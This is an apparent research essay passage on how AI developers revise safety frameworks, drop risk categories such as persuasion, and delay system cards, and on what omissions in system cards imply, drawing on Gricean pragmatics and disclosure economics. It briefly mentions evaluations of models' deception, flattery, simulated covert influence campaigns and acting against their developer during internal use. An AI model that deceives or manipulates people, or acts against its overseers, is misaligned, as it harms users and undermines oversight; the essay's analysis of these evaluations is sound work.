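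OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations, but it is unclear who inside the company is responsible for the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) stated that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) attributes that report to the Financial Times and adds that OpenAI disputes it, saying the team still exists.

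OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices were stricter than before. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treated full safety cases as an aspiration.

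OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still used the existing categories and the High and Critical levels. Its findings give little sign that OpenAI was waiting for easier rules. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a publicly released model, the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), whose review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is otherwise often critical, credits OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging".

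OpenAI announced the rewrite just as its strictest rule was about to apply, which would normally be suspicious, but it then designated Astra under the old text. OpenAI could still use the new framework to raise the Critical threshold or remove the duty to halt development, even while writing the August safeguards into policy. Those are the two passages to compare first with the old text when the new framework is published.

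### How quiet the changes were

Critics have accused both companies of making changes quietly. The table compares what each company announced with what readers had to find for themselves.

| Change | What the company announced | What was harder to find | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to define ASL-4, dropped by Anthropic | A new structure for the safeguard levels | The end of the promise, which a marked-up comparison file discussed | Obsolete, in May 2025 |
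| Numerical thresholds, replaced by Anthropic in 2024 | A more flexible policy | How much precision the new descriptions lost | SaferAI, soon after publication |
| ASL-3 security, narrowed by Anthropic in May 2025 | A change of scope, described as minor | How many employees the exception covered | Greenblatt, after the ASL-3 announcement |
| OpenAI's 2025 revision | New capability levels and the exception for competitors | The end of promised tests on fine-tuned models | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the author of the critique |
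| Commitment to pause, dropped by Anthropic in February 2026 | The change itself, with a long public defence | Nothing of similar importance, as far as is known | GovAI's analysts, among others |

The charge fits the ASL-4 promise only in part. Anthropic did not explicitly mention in its main version history that it had dropped the promise, but it linked the comparison file on the same page. Obsolete updated its article after publication to make this clear. Anyone could have found the change, but few people seem to have noticed it until there was a model to which the promise would have applied. A comparison file shows every edit, so readers have to work out which ones matter.

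Adler made a more specific complaint, accusing OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its own list of changes left out the tests on fine-tuned models. Readers reasonably assume such a list is complete, so an omission misleads them more than a long document does.

Nobody could fairly call version 3 quiet, given Karnofsky's long and candid public defence of it.

Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it can change its policy whenever it likes. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and that the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process prevents a single executive from rewriting a threshold before a launch, but it gives no say to anyone outside the company's own governance.

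### The case for revising

Early frameworks needed revision because they set thresholds for abilities that no model had, with tests that nobody had tried on such models. OpenAI's 2023 framework planned to judge safeguards by repeating capability tests, a clear mistake that the 2025 version corrected. The 2025 version also covered the risk that a model might act against the company during internal use, which the 2023 framework had dealt with in one sentence. A company that had to keep every early rule would waste effort on safeguards that do little and might miss dangers it had not foreseen.

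Both companies also argue that one developer can achieve little by holding back alone. OpenAI's leaders propose safety standards that several developers would share in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground, whereas common rules would let each lab know what its rivals had to do. The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

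This argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, one company's pause may protect few people. But a developer with a clear lead can delay the danger by pausing. Unilateral promises have also influenced other developers, as shown by the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one.

Using competition to justify a later change has another problem, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI already had competitors in 2023 and could foresee that a pause would be expensive. If the only difference now is that the expense is close, the company has learned little since it made the promise.

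### Telling correction from avoidance

Five features of a revision help to distinguish a correction from avoidance:

- Timing: a change made long before any model approaches the threshold is less suspect than one made during preparations for a launch.
- Direction: a company that is fixing errors should sometimes make its rules stricter.
- Notice: the company should point out the important changes itself and describe their size accurately.
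- Stated reasons: a correction should rest on something the company has learned about the danger or the safeguards, beyond how much the rule would cost.
- Whether the old rule was about to bind: the company gains most from a change if it would otherwise have had to do something expensive soon.

None of the five features can prove a motive. The last deserves the most weight because it shows whether there was anything to avoid. Good notice lets others object to a change, but a company can announce a self-serving change openly.

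Anthropic's security change of May 2025 does badly on most of them. The company made the standard easier to meet eight days before announcing that it was meeting it. Anthropic did disclose the change, but by calling it minor, the company played down an exception whose size outsiders could not judge. The old rule was about to apply, since Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

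Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change. Stopping theft by an employee who works with the weights every day is extremely difficult, and the original standard may have asked for more than Anthropic intended. But Anthropic could have found this out and changed the rule months earlier. The evidence suggests that it was avoiding a safeguard, though nobody outside the company knows whether it would have failed the old standard. It was not avoiding a designation, because it applied the ASL-3 label anyway.

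Version 3 is a more mixed case. It lightened the policy's heaviest duty but added regular Risk Reports and some external review. Anthropic announced the change in full. Some of its reasons concerned the limits of knowledge, since the old rule worked badly because it required firm answers that even a large trial had not supplied. Others concerned cost and competition. The old rule was not about to constrain Anthropic within days, but the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that it would within two years.

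Anthropic had good grounds for changing how the policy worked. Dropping the pause is harder to justify as a correction, because the company had not found that the models would be less dangerous than it had feared. It had concluded that the disadvantages of keeping its promise to pause were too great. It therefore avoided a duty, but did so publicly and gave arguments that others could answer.

The change also reduced the incentive to avoid a designation. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had reached its automated research threshold, this did not clearly oblige it to stop anything. The nearest equivalent under the old policy would have triggered the security requirements that Karnofsky thought might force a long pause.

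## Dropped risk categories and missing system cards

Removing a risk category goes further than raising a threshold, because no later test result can then lead to a designation. A developer that raises a threshold usually keeps testing for the ability, and a capable enough model will still cross the new line. A developer that removes the category may also stop publishing results. In its framework, OpenAI promises to release capability evaluations "for each Tracked Category" with major launches, so this promise does not cover risks it does not track. Outsiders who think a threshold has been set too high can compare new scores with the old wording, but only if the developer still publishes the scores.

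### Persuasion

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group covering chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from low to critical. A critical rating for persuasion meant, roughly, that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories. It said it would instead address the risk through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse, including covert influence operations. The last two measures apply mainly once people are using a model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess before release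 whether a model could manipulate people, for instance to swing an election.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its five new criteria for a tracked category, which it had based partly on Meta's framework. A risk must meet all five. OpenAI did not publish its reasoning on each criterion, so the last column below shows only one way of applying them.

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
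|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal route to severe harm | Arguable, for example through propaganda that incites mass violence |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | In part: tests can measure changed opinions, which are a long way from the harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful: a manipulated election fits neither measure well |
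| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Arguable: propaganda is old, but tailored conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Doubtful: opinions shift slowly and opponents can reply, though an election is hard to rerun |

OpenAI's strongest argument for dropping persuasion as a risk category is about severity. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, which it said it supported in Florida and California.

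However, the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. In the same revision, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category, arguing that a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. Faster research can harm people only indirectly. If that is enough to track self-improvement, OpenAI needed to explain why an indirect route to catastrophe through politics is not enough to track persuasion.

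OpenAI could have made persuasion a "research category" instead of dropping it. The 2025 framework introduced these categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. For each, OpenAI commits to developing its account of the danger, working on better tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that persuasion did not even become a research category. He had thought its inclusion one of the best features of the first framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. One research category, long-range autonomy, does include a part of persuasion, the ability to deceive people during a cyberattack.

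Other critics thought OpenAI had misjudged the danger. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. But an AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI found it reasonable to rely on terms of service. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Most people would indeed count some persuasion as a benefit. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

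### Whether the persuasion rule was about to bind

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about companies downgrading risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description well, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 as medium for persuasion, the highest rating at which its old framework allowed a release. If a later model had rated one level higher, OpenAI could not have released it under that framework until safeguards brought the rating down.

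In OpenAI's own tests, its models came fairly close to that step. In one test, human judges compared a model's arguments with replies people had posted on a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. In the January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI placed its models between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human writers, and treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman. OpenAI released o3 the day after it changed the framework. The o3 card was the first under the new rules, so it contained no persuasion rating.

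This timing gives some reason for suspicion. But nothing public indicates that o3 would have scored above medium, and a high percentile among Reddit writers is weak evidence that a model could do severe harm. OpenAI also said publicly that it was dropping the category and explained why.

### Later evidence on persuasion

Experiments published since then weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to test. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris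 moved Trump supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Developers could run trials like these before a launch, although such trials need far more people and time than an automated test. The results do not show whether the harm would be severe, because the participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot and a propagandist would first have to get people to listen.

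One finding gives OpenAI some support. If training and instructions affect persuasiveness more than a model's size does, a propagandist could adapt a modest model that anyone can download, so holding back a frontier model would prevent less harm. But the same finding means a developer could make its own model much more persuasive by accident, for example by training it to please users, and might not notice without a test.

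European regulators took a different view from OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were concerned that a draft code of practice made testing for disinformation voluntary, but the final code, of July 2025, requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, where they appear to remain. The table of contents of the GPT-6.2 system card, from November 2026, lists neither as a tracked category.

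OpenAI reasoned that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment. A company cannot fully study the danger without access to classified information, so OpenAI planned to consult US national security officials. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about such weapons and tests whether they do.

This argument applies better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Someone building a crude radiological device needs radioactive material but little classified knowledge. OpenAI called the two risks related but distinct, and prioritized nuclear research because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm. That explains why it studied nuclear risk first, but not why radiological weapons should lack a threshold.

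If OpenAI found that a model could help with either kind of weapon, its framework suggests the company would heighten safeguards in consultation with the government. The model would not receive a High or Critical designation, so the duties before release and the duty to halt development would not apply automatically. This probably reduces protection only slightly while fissile material stays hard to get.

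### Cards that came late or not at all

A developer can keep a risk category in its framework but still leave the public without a finding by releasing a model without a system card. Three releases in 2025 drew complaints about missing system cards.

| Model | Released | What followed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | A short model card on 16 April and a fuller one in late April | The release was "experimental" |
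| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; some safety results on a web page on 14 May | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | A model card on 20 August | None in public, as far as is known |

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it considered the release experimental. But Google had presented the model as its most intelligent, and within days it let anyone use it for free. The experimental label might have been a good reason if only a few testers had been using the model.

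The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages long and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell how the model compared with the framework's thresholds. Google later reported that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level, but that its cybersecurity results had reached the lower alert threshold. The delay therefore did not conceal a designation, but the public used the model for weeks without knowing how close it was to one.

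In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a pledge it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their models, and about any part that governments and outside experts play in those assessments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The charge is harder to prove because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, but a report loses much of its value if it is published after millions of people have started using the model.

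OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 has more support in its own rules. Its framework covers "every frontier model" it plans to release, but covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke later pointed out that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of using a model and was not more intelligent than o3. The results OpenAI published in May covered topics such as harmful answers, jailbreaks and factual errors, but not the tracked categories.

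If o3 was the more capable model in every dangerous area, a separate assessment of GPT-4.1 would probably have added little. But deciding that a model is not at the frontier requires a judgement about its capabilities, and without a system card outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgement. Bogen complained to Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. The day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which also depends on what counts as "frontier".

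xAI could not have used that argument for Grok 4, because Elon Musk had introduced it as the smartest AI in the world. A week after the launch, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing it without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card came six weeks after the launch, on the same day as a revised version of xAI's risk framework. It included tests of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, measures of deception and flattery, and an account of the filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

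Of the three cases, Grok 4 is the hardest to excuse, because xAI apparently had results when it released the model and did not share them, when users and outside experts could have asked for stronger safeguards. However, no public evidence shows that any of the three companies withheld a system card to avoid a designation. Rushed launches and understaffed safety teams could cause the same delays.

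### The latest cards

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards promptly for their main models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, the day the model was released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the card for those models are both dated 9 November.

OpenAI also covers smaller releases much more fully than it did in April 2025. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and an October update to GPT-6 Luna, as well as a card for an image classifier. OpenAI now keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card, including a correction to some health test results after a faulty setup. Under this practice, a release like GPT-4.1 would probably get at least an addendum, though a list of published documents doesn't show which releases have none.

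Even system cards published on time differ in which risks they report findings on. The table compares the findings Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 with Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5. It omits Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, which may divide the risks differently.

| Risk | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (17 November 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
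| Biological and chemical weapons | High for both Astra and Sol | Treated as meeting the lower threshold, not the higher one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not a tracked category | No threshold |
| Cybersecurity | Critical for both | Test results and safeguards, but no threshold |
| Automated AI research | High for Astra, not for Sol | Threshold not met |
| Misaligned behaviour | Test results, but not a tracked category | Risk of catastrophe judged low |
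| Persuasion and influence | Not a tracked category | Test of simulated influence campaigns, but no threshold |

The most striking difference is in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports its cyber tests in a separate part of the card from the evaluations under its scaling policy, so even a much stronger result would not lead to a designation, whereas one did at OpenAI. Anthropic said in earlier versions of the policy that cyber operations needed more study before it could set a designation for them.

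Anthropic has assessed the risk and taken precautions. It wrote that it saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and it temporarily set its filters to block more than usual. It gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest cyber model at the time of its release. A designation might require safeguards like these, but Anthropic chose them case by case and could relax them without showing that a model had fallen below a published level.

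Anthropic has no threshold for influence operations, but it tests how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better on this test than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review of the November card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 shows that Anthropic ran such a test again. Planning a campaign is a different skill from changing someone's mind, so these scores would not replace the persuasion ratings OpenAI gave up. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so a worrying result could lead to a designation there but not at OpenAI or Anthropic.

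## What silence about a risk category implies

Suppose a developer publishes a system card with findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but nothing on automated AI research. Some readers will conclude that the model poses no danger in that area, because the developer would otherwise have mentioned it. Others will conclude that the developer found something worrying and left it out. Philosophers of language have studied how an omission can convey a message, and economists have worked out when a reader should take an omission as bad news.

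### When leaving something out denies it

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people usually treat conversation as a cooperative effort and expect each other to follow rules he called maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Listeners who assume a speaker is following these maxims can work out unspoken messages, which Grice called implicatures.

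In an example from the textbook chapter *Pragmatics*, Aya asks Bo whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo replies that Raj fed the cat. Aya infers that Raj did not clean the litterbox, because a helpful answer would have mentioned both jobs if he had done them. She also has to assume that Bo knows what Raj did. Otherwise she can infer only that Bo isn't sure about the litterbox.

What silence implies also depends on the question. If Aya had asked only whether the cat had eaten, Bo's reply would have implied nothing about the litterbox. Readers of a system card can treat the developer's safety framework as the question, because it shows which risks to expect findings on. OpenAI promises results for each category it tracks, so silence about AI self-improvement in a major launch's system card would resemble Bo's answer. Silence about nuclear weapons, which OpenAI no longer tracks,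 would imply much less.

A missing section on AI research can suggest that the model has crossed the threshold, by the same reasoning as in Grice's best-known example, which the handout *Grice on Implicature* reproduces. A professor writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the pupil is not very good at philosophy, because the professor knows the pupil's work and could easily have praised it. A more trusting reader would take the missing section to mean that the model has not crossed the threshold, because they would expect a cooperative developer to mention a crossing.

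A developer could also easily write that its model is far below the AI research threshold. Readers would want to know about a reassuring finding as well as a worrying one, so a fully cooperative developer would probably report whichever it had. Silence therefore suggests that the developer has no finding or is not being fully cooperative.

Grice described several ways of failing to follow a maxim, and a developer could do any of them:

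- Violating it quietly: the developer leaves out the finding and hopes that nobody notices, which is likely to mislead readers.
- Opting out: the developer states openly that it will not publish its results on AI research.
- Facing a clash: the developer cannot be as informative as readers want without going beyond its evidence.
- Flouting it: the developer leaves out something so obvious that readers are bound to look for a hidden message, as with the professor's letter.

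A missing section in a long technical document is unlikely to be a deliberate hint. The other three explanations are more plausible, and a developer that opts out or faces a clash can easily say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that speakers can cancel an implicature of this kind by adding a few words, as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do". A developer could likewise write that it has not assessed AI research, and readers would no longer take its silence as a denial. If it adds nothing, it may leave a false impression without writing a false sentence, which the encyclopedia classes as misleading but not as lying.

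### What a gap can mean

There are four main explanations for the missing section:

- Not tested: the developer ran no tests on AI research, perhaps because it was short of time or regarded the model as a minor update.
- Tested and low: the results were so far below the threshold that staff did not think them worth including.
- Tested and worrying: the results were close to the threshold or above it, and the developer kept them back.
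- Thought irrelevant: the developer's framework has no threshold for this risk, or staff thought that the risk could not arise with this kind of model.

Only the third explanation involves withholding bad news, and the developer may have a good reason to do so, such as needing to finish checking a test result. Companies have left gaps in their reporting for different reasons. OpenAI's o3 system card had no persuasion rating because OpenAI had just dropped the category. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it apparently had test results by then.

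### Why silence should hide nothing

Economists start by assuming that the speaker is self-interested. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may state a number, state a minimum or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later.

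If a seller says nothing about how many apples are in a box, buyers should conclude that it is empty. A seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has told them, so the seller does best by telling them everything.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. Milgrom also had regulators and the firms they regulate in mind.

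In a simple example, five developers have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where a higher score means a safer model. Readers know these five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer knows its own score, can publish it at no cost, and wants readers to think its score is as high as possible.

| Scores of the silent developers | Readers' average estimate for them | Who gains by publishing |
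|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. It need not happen in rounds, because developers can work through the reasoning in advance. Every developer publishes except the one with the worst score, and readers can infer that score from its silence.

In Grossman's model, laws that require disclosure achieve nothing beyond what a law against lying achieves. This holds even though Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, which gives the seller the most reason to mislead. If the same reasoning held for system cards, missing sections would do little harm.

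Readers can also apply Grossman's rule to vague statements, such as Anthropic's public report in August 2026 that AI had not yet sped up the company's work by a factor of two. A company with a much lower estimate could have written "less than 1.5", so a reader following the rule would have guessed a figure just below two, which matches Anthropic's private estimate.

### When the developer may not have tested

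The apple buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. In one, investors cannot be sure that the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none.

Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a formula that can be applied to safety scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and there is a 20% chance that a developer did not test and cannot prove that it didn't. A developer that did test publishes its score if it is above a cut-off, T, and otherwise stays silent.

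Readers who see silence have two cases to average. With probability 0.2, the developer did not test, and their best estimate of its score is 50. With probability 0.8 × T/100, it tested and scored below T, and their best estimate is T/2. Their estimate for a silent developer is therefore

(0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × T/100 × T/2) / (0.2 + 0.8 × T/100).

A developer that scores exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 50T − 2,500 = 0, and the positive solution is about 30.9. Developers that tested and scored below 31 stay silent, and readers treat them as if they had scored 31. A developer with a score of 5 gains 26 points by staying silent. The silence of low scorers also lowers readers' estimate for developers that did not test to 31, although their average score is 50.

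If the chance that a developer did not test is p, the cut-off works out at 100√p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that the developer did not test | Cut-off | Chance that a silent developer tested and is hiding a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 18 | 78% |
| 20% | 31 | 55% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |

Even a small chance that the developer did not test lets it hide some bad results. If that chance is 1%, the developer can hide any score below 9, although readers will be fairly sure that it is hiding something. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the cut-off below which firms can hide results falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An outside evaluator could have a similar effect on AI developers just by confirming that a company had run its AI research tests, without revealing the results.

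In this model, chance determines which developers have tested, but a real developer chooses whether to test. A developer that could test in secret and hide a bad result without expense or penalty would want to do so, because readers would rate it at about 55 on average instead of 31. The duties and legal risk that come with knowing about a danger may still deter it.

### Other reasons the worst-case reading can fail

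Readers must also be able to check what the developer publishes. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist. A public benchmark score is more like the diamond's weight, because outsiders can check it once they can use the model. A finding that a model cannot greatly speed up a company's research is harder to check, since even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range.

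Readers' attention is also limited. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer therefore assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. If a developer runs twelve tests of a model's ability to do AI research and has room for only three in its card, a sceptical reader should assume that the other nine results were no more reassuring than the worst of the three.

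Publishing may also harm the developer. Smith describes models in which disclosure causes a fixed loss, for example by helping competitors. If that loss is equivalent to 10 points, the cut-off in the example is 20, even when everyone has tested. A developer with a score of 15 stays silent because readers then rate it at 10, whereas publishing would leave it with only 5. Smith thinks such losses are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information. This seems to fit AI research at the largest developers, which can hardly avoid noticing how fast their own models are improving.

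The example also assumes that everybody prefers a high safety score, but a model's ability to automate research worries regulators and may please investors. A developer might leave out a low capability result because it makes the model look weak, or a high one because it could trigger duties. Smith summarises a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which very good news can provoke someone else to harm the firm, and the firm sometimes discloses only middling results. Silence could then mean that the result was either very low or very high.

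Developers with good news may also keep quiet. Harbaugh and To (2005) show that, among those with good news, the least impressive gain most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the speaker look worse. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might therefore leave out a reassuring result that everybody expects.

However, companies volunteer bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites research on company forecasts that found this, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical fits this pattern. When a company has published findings that were damaging to it, readers have somewhat less reason to assume the worst about a later omission.

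### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling works only if readers draw the sceptical conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. The researchers recorded what each side did and asked what it believed about the other.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

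Readers of system cards are more like the receivers without feedback, because they may never learn what a developer left out. Some, such as regulators and professional evaluators, have more experience than most participants in an experiment. But journalists and customers also read system cards, and a developer may care just as much about their opinion.

Even a minority of trusting readers can let developers withhold many bad results. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose every developer has tested and publishing is free. A share n of readers ignore the silence and assume an average score of 50, while the others assume T/2, where T is the cut-off below which developers stay silent. If developers care about readers' average estimate, T = 100n / (1 + n). When a quarter of readers are trusting, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. When half are, the cut-off rises to 33, slightly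 higher than in the example where 20% of developers had not tested.

### How far one omission should move a reader

In practice a reader should rarely treat silence as proof of the worst. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, allows a more moderate conclusion. Suppose a reader initially puts the probability that a model has crossed the AI research threshold at 0.3. The reader also thinks that the developer would omit the topic with probability 0.6 if the model had crossed it and 0.3 if it had not. The probability after seeing the omission is

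(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39, or about 0.46.

The omission is real evidence, but the reader should still think it slightly more likely that the model has not crossed the threshold.

A reader can estimate the 0.6 and the 0.3 by adding up the four explanations for a gap. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

| Explanation for the omission | Probability if the model has crossed | Probability if it has not |
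|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tested and low | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tested and worrying | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Thought irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Weak tests may give low results for a model that has crossed the threshold, and a model close to the threshold may get worrying results without having crossed it. With these numbers, there is about a 40% chance that the developer is holding back worrying results. That is the most likely single explanation, but accusing the developer of concealment would still be wrong more often than right.

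Other facts about the developer change the two totals and therefore the conclusion. In each row below, the reader starts from a probability of 0.3.

| What the reader knows | Omission if crossed | Omission if not crossed | Probability after the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Earlier cards always had a finding | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| The developer uses a standard template without this topic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
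| The developer withholds all such results for security | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The developer withholds only results it considers sensitive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Silence about a risk category is more suspicious when the developer used to report on it, because innocent explanations are less likely. A developer that assessed its last four models for AI research capability probably has the tests and considers the topic relevant. Past reporting matters less if the new model is a small update or the developer has announced that it is dropping the category. After such an announcement, the reason for dropping the category matters more than its absence from each later card.

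If a developer's standard report template has no section on a risk category, silence about that category is weaker evidence of what the tests showed, because the section would be missing whatever the results. But the developer designed the template and could have added a section for an important result.

Security can be a good reason to withhold results, for instance if they would show attackers what a model can do. But the silence still suggests that the results were worrying unless the developer would have withheld reassuring results too. If the developer calls results sensitive only when a model is very capable, then calling them sensitive suggests that the model is very capable.

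The starting probability matters as much as the omission. If a small model has only a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold, an omission that is twice as likely after a crossing raises that probability to about 4%. A reader who infers a crossing from every omission in a small model's card will nearly always be wrong.

Outsiders can sometimes get better evidence by asking the developer directly, because the developer can then no longer have omitted the topic by oversight or because it seemed irrelevant. When OpenAI did not tell Nolan what level its research model had reached, its silence was more informative than a gap in a routine document. But companies often decline to discuss an incident while they are investigating it, and OpenAI might have responded the same way if the model had fallen well short of Critical.

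## Whether sincerity norms can govern a declaration

Rules about honesty mostly concern what people say. A developer clearly breaks them if it calls a model harmless while believing it dangerous, but one that delays a designation for three months may not have lied. Philosophers have studied what speakers owe their listeners when they state a fact, and how this changes when they make something so by declaring it. Their work helps show which kinds of designation avoidance are dishonest, and what sort of rule might cover the rest.

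### What speakers owe when they state a fact

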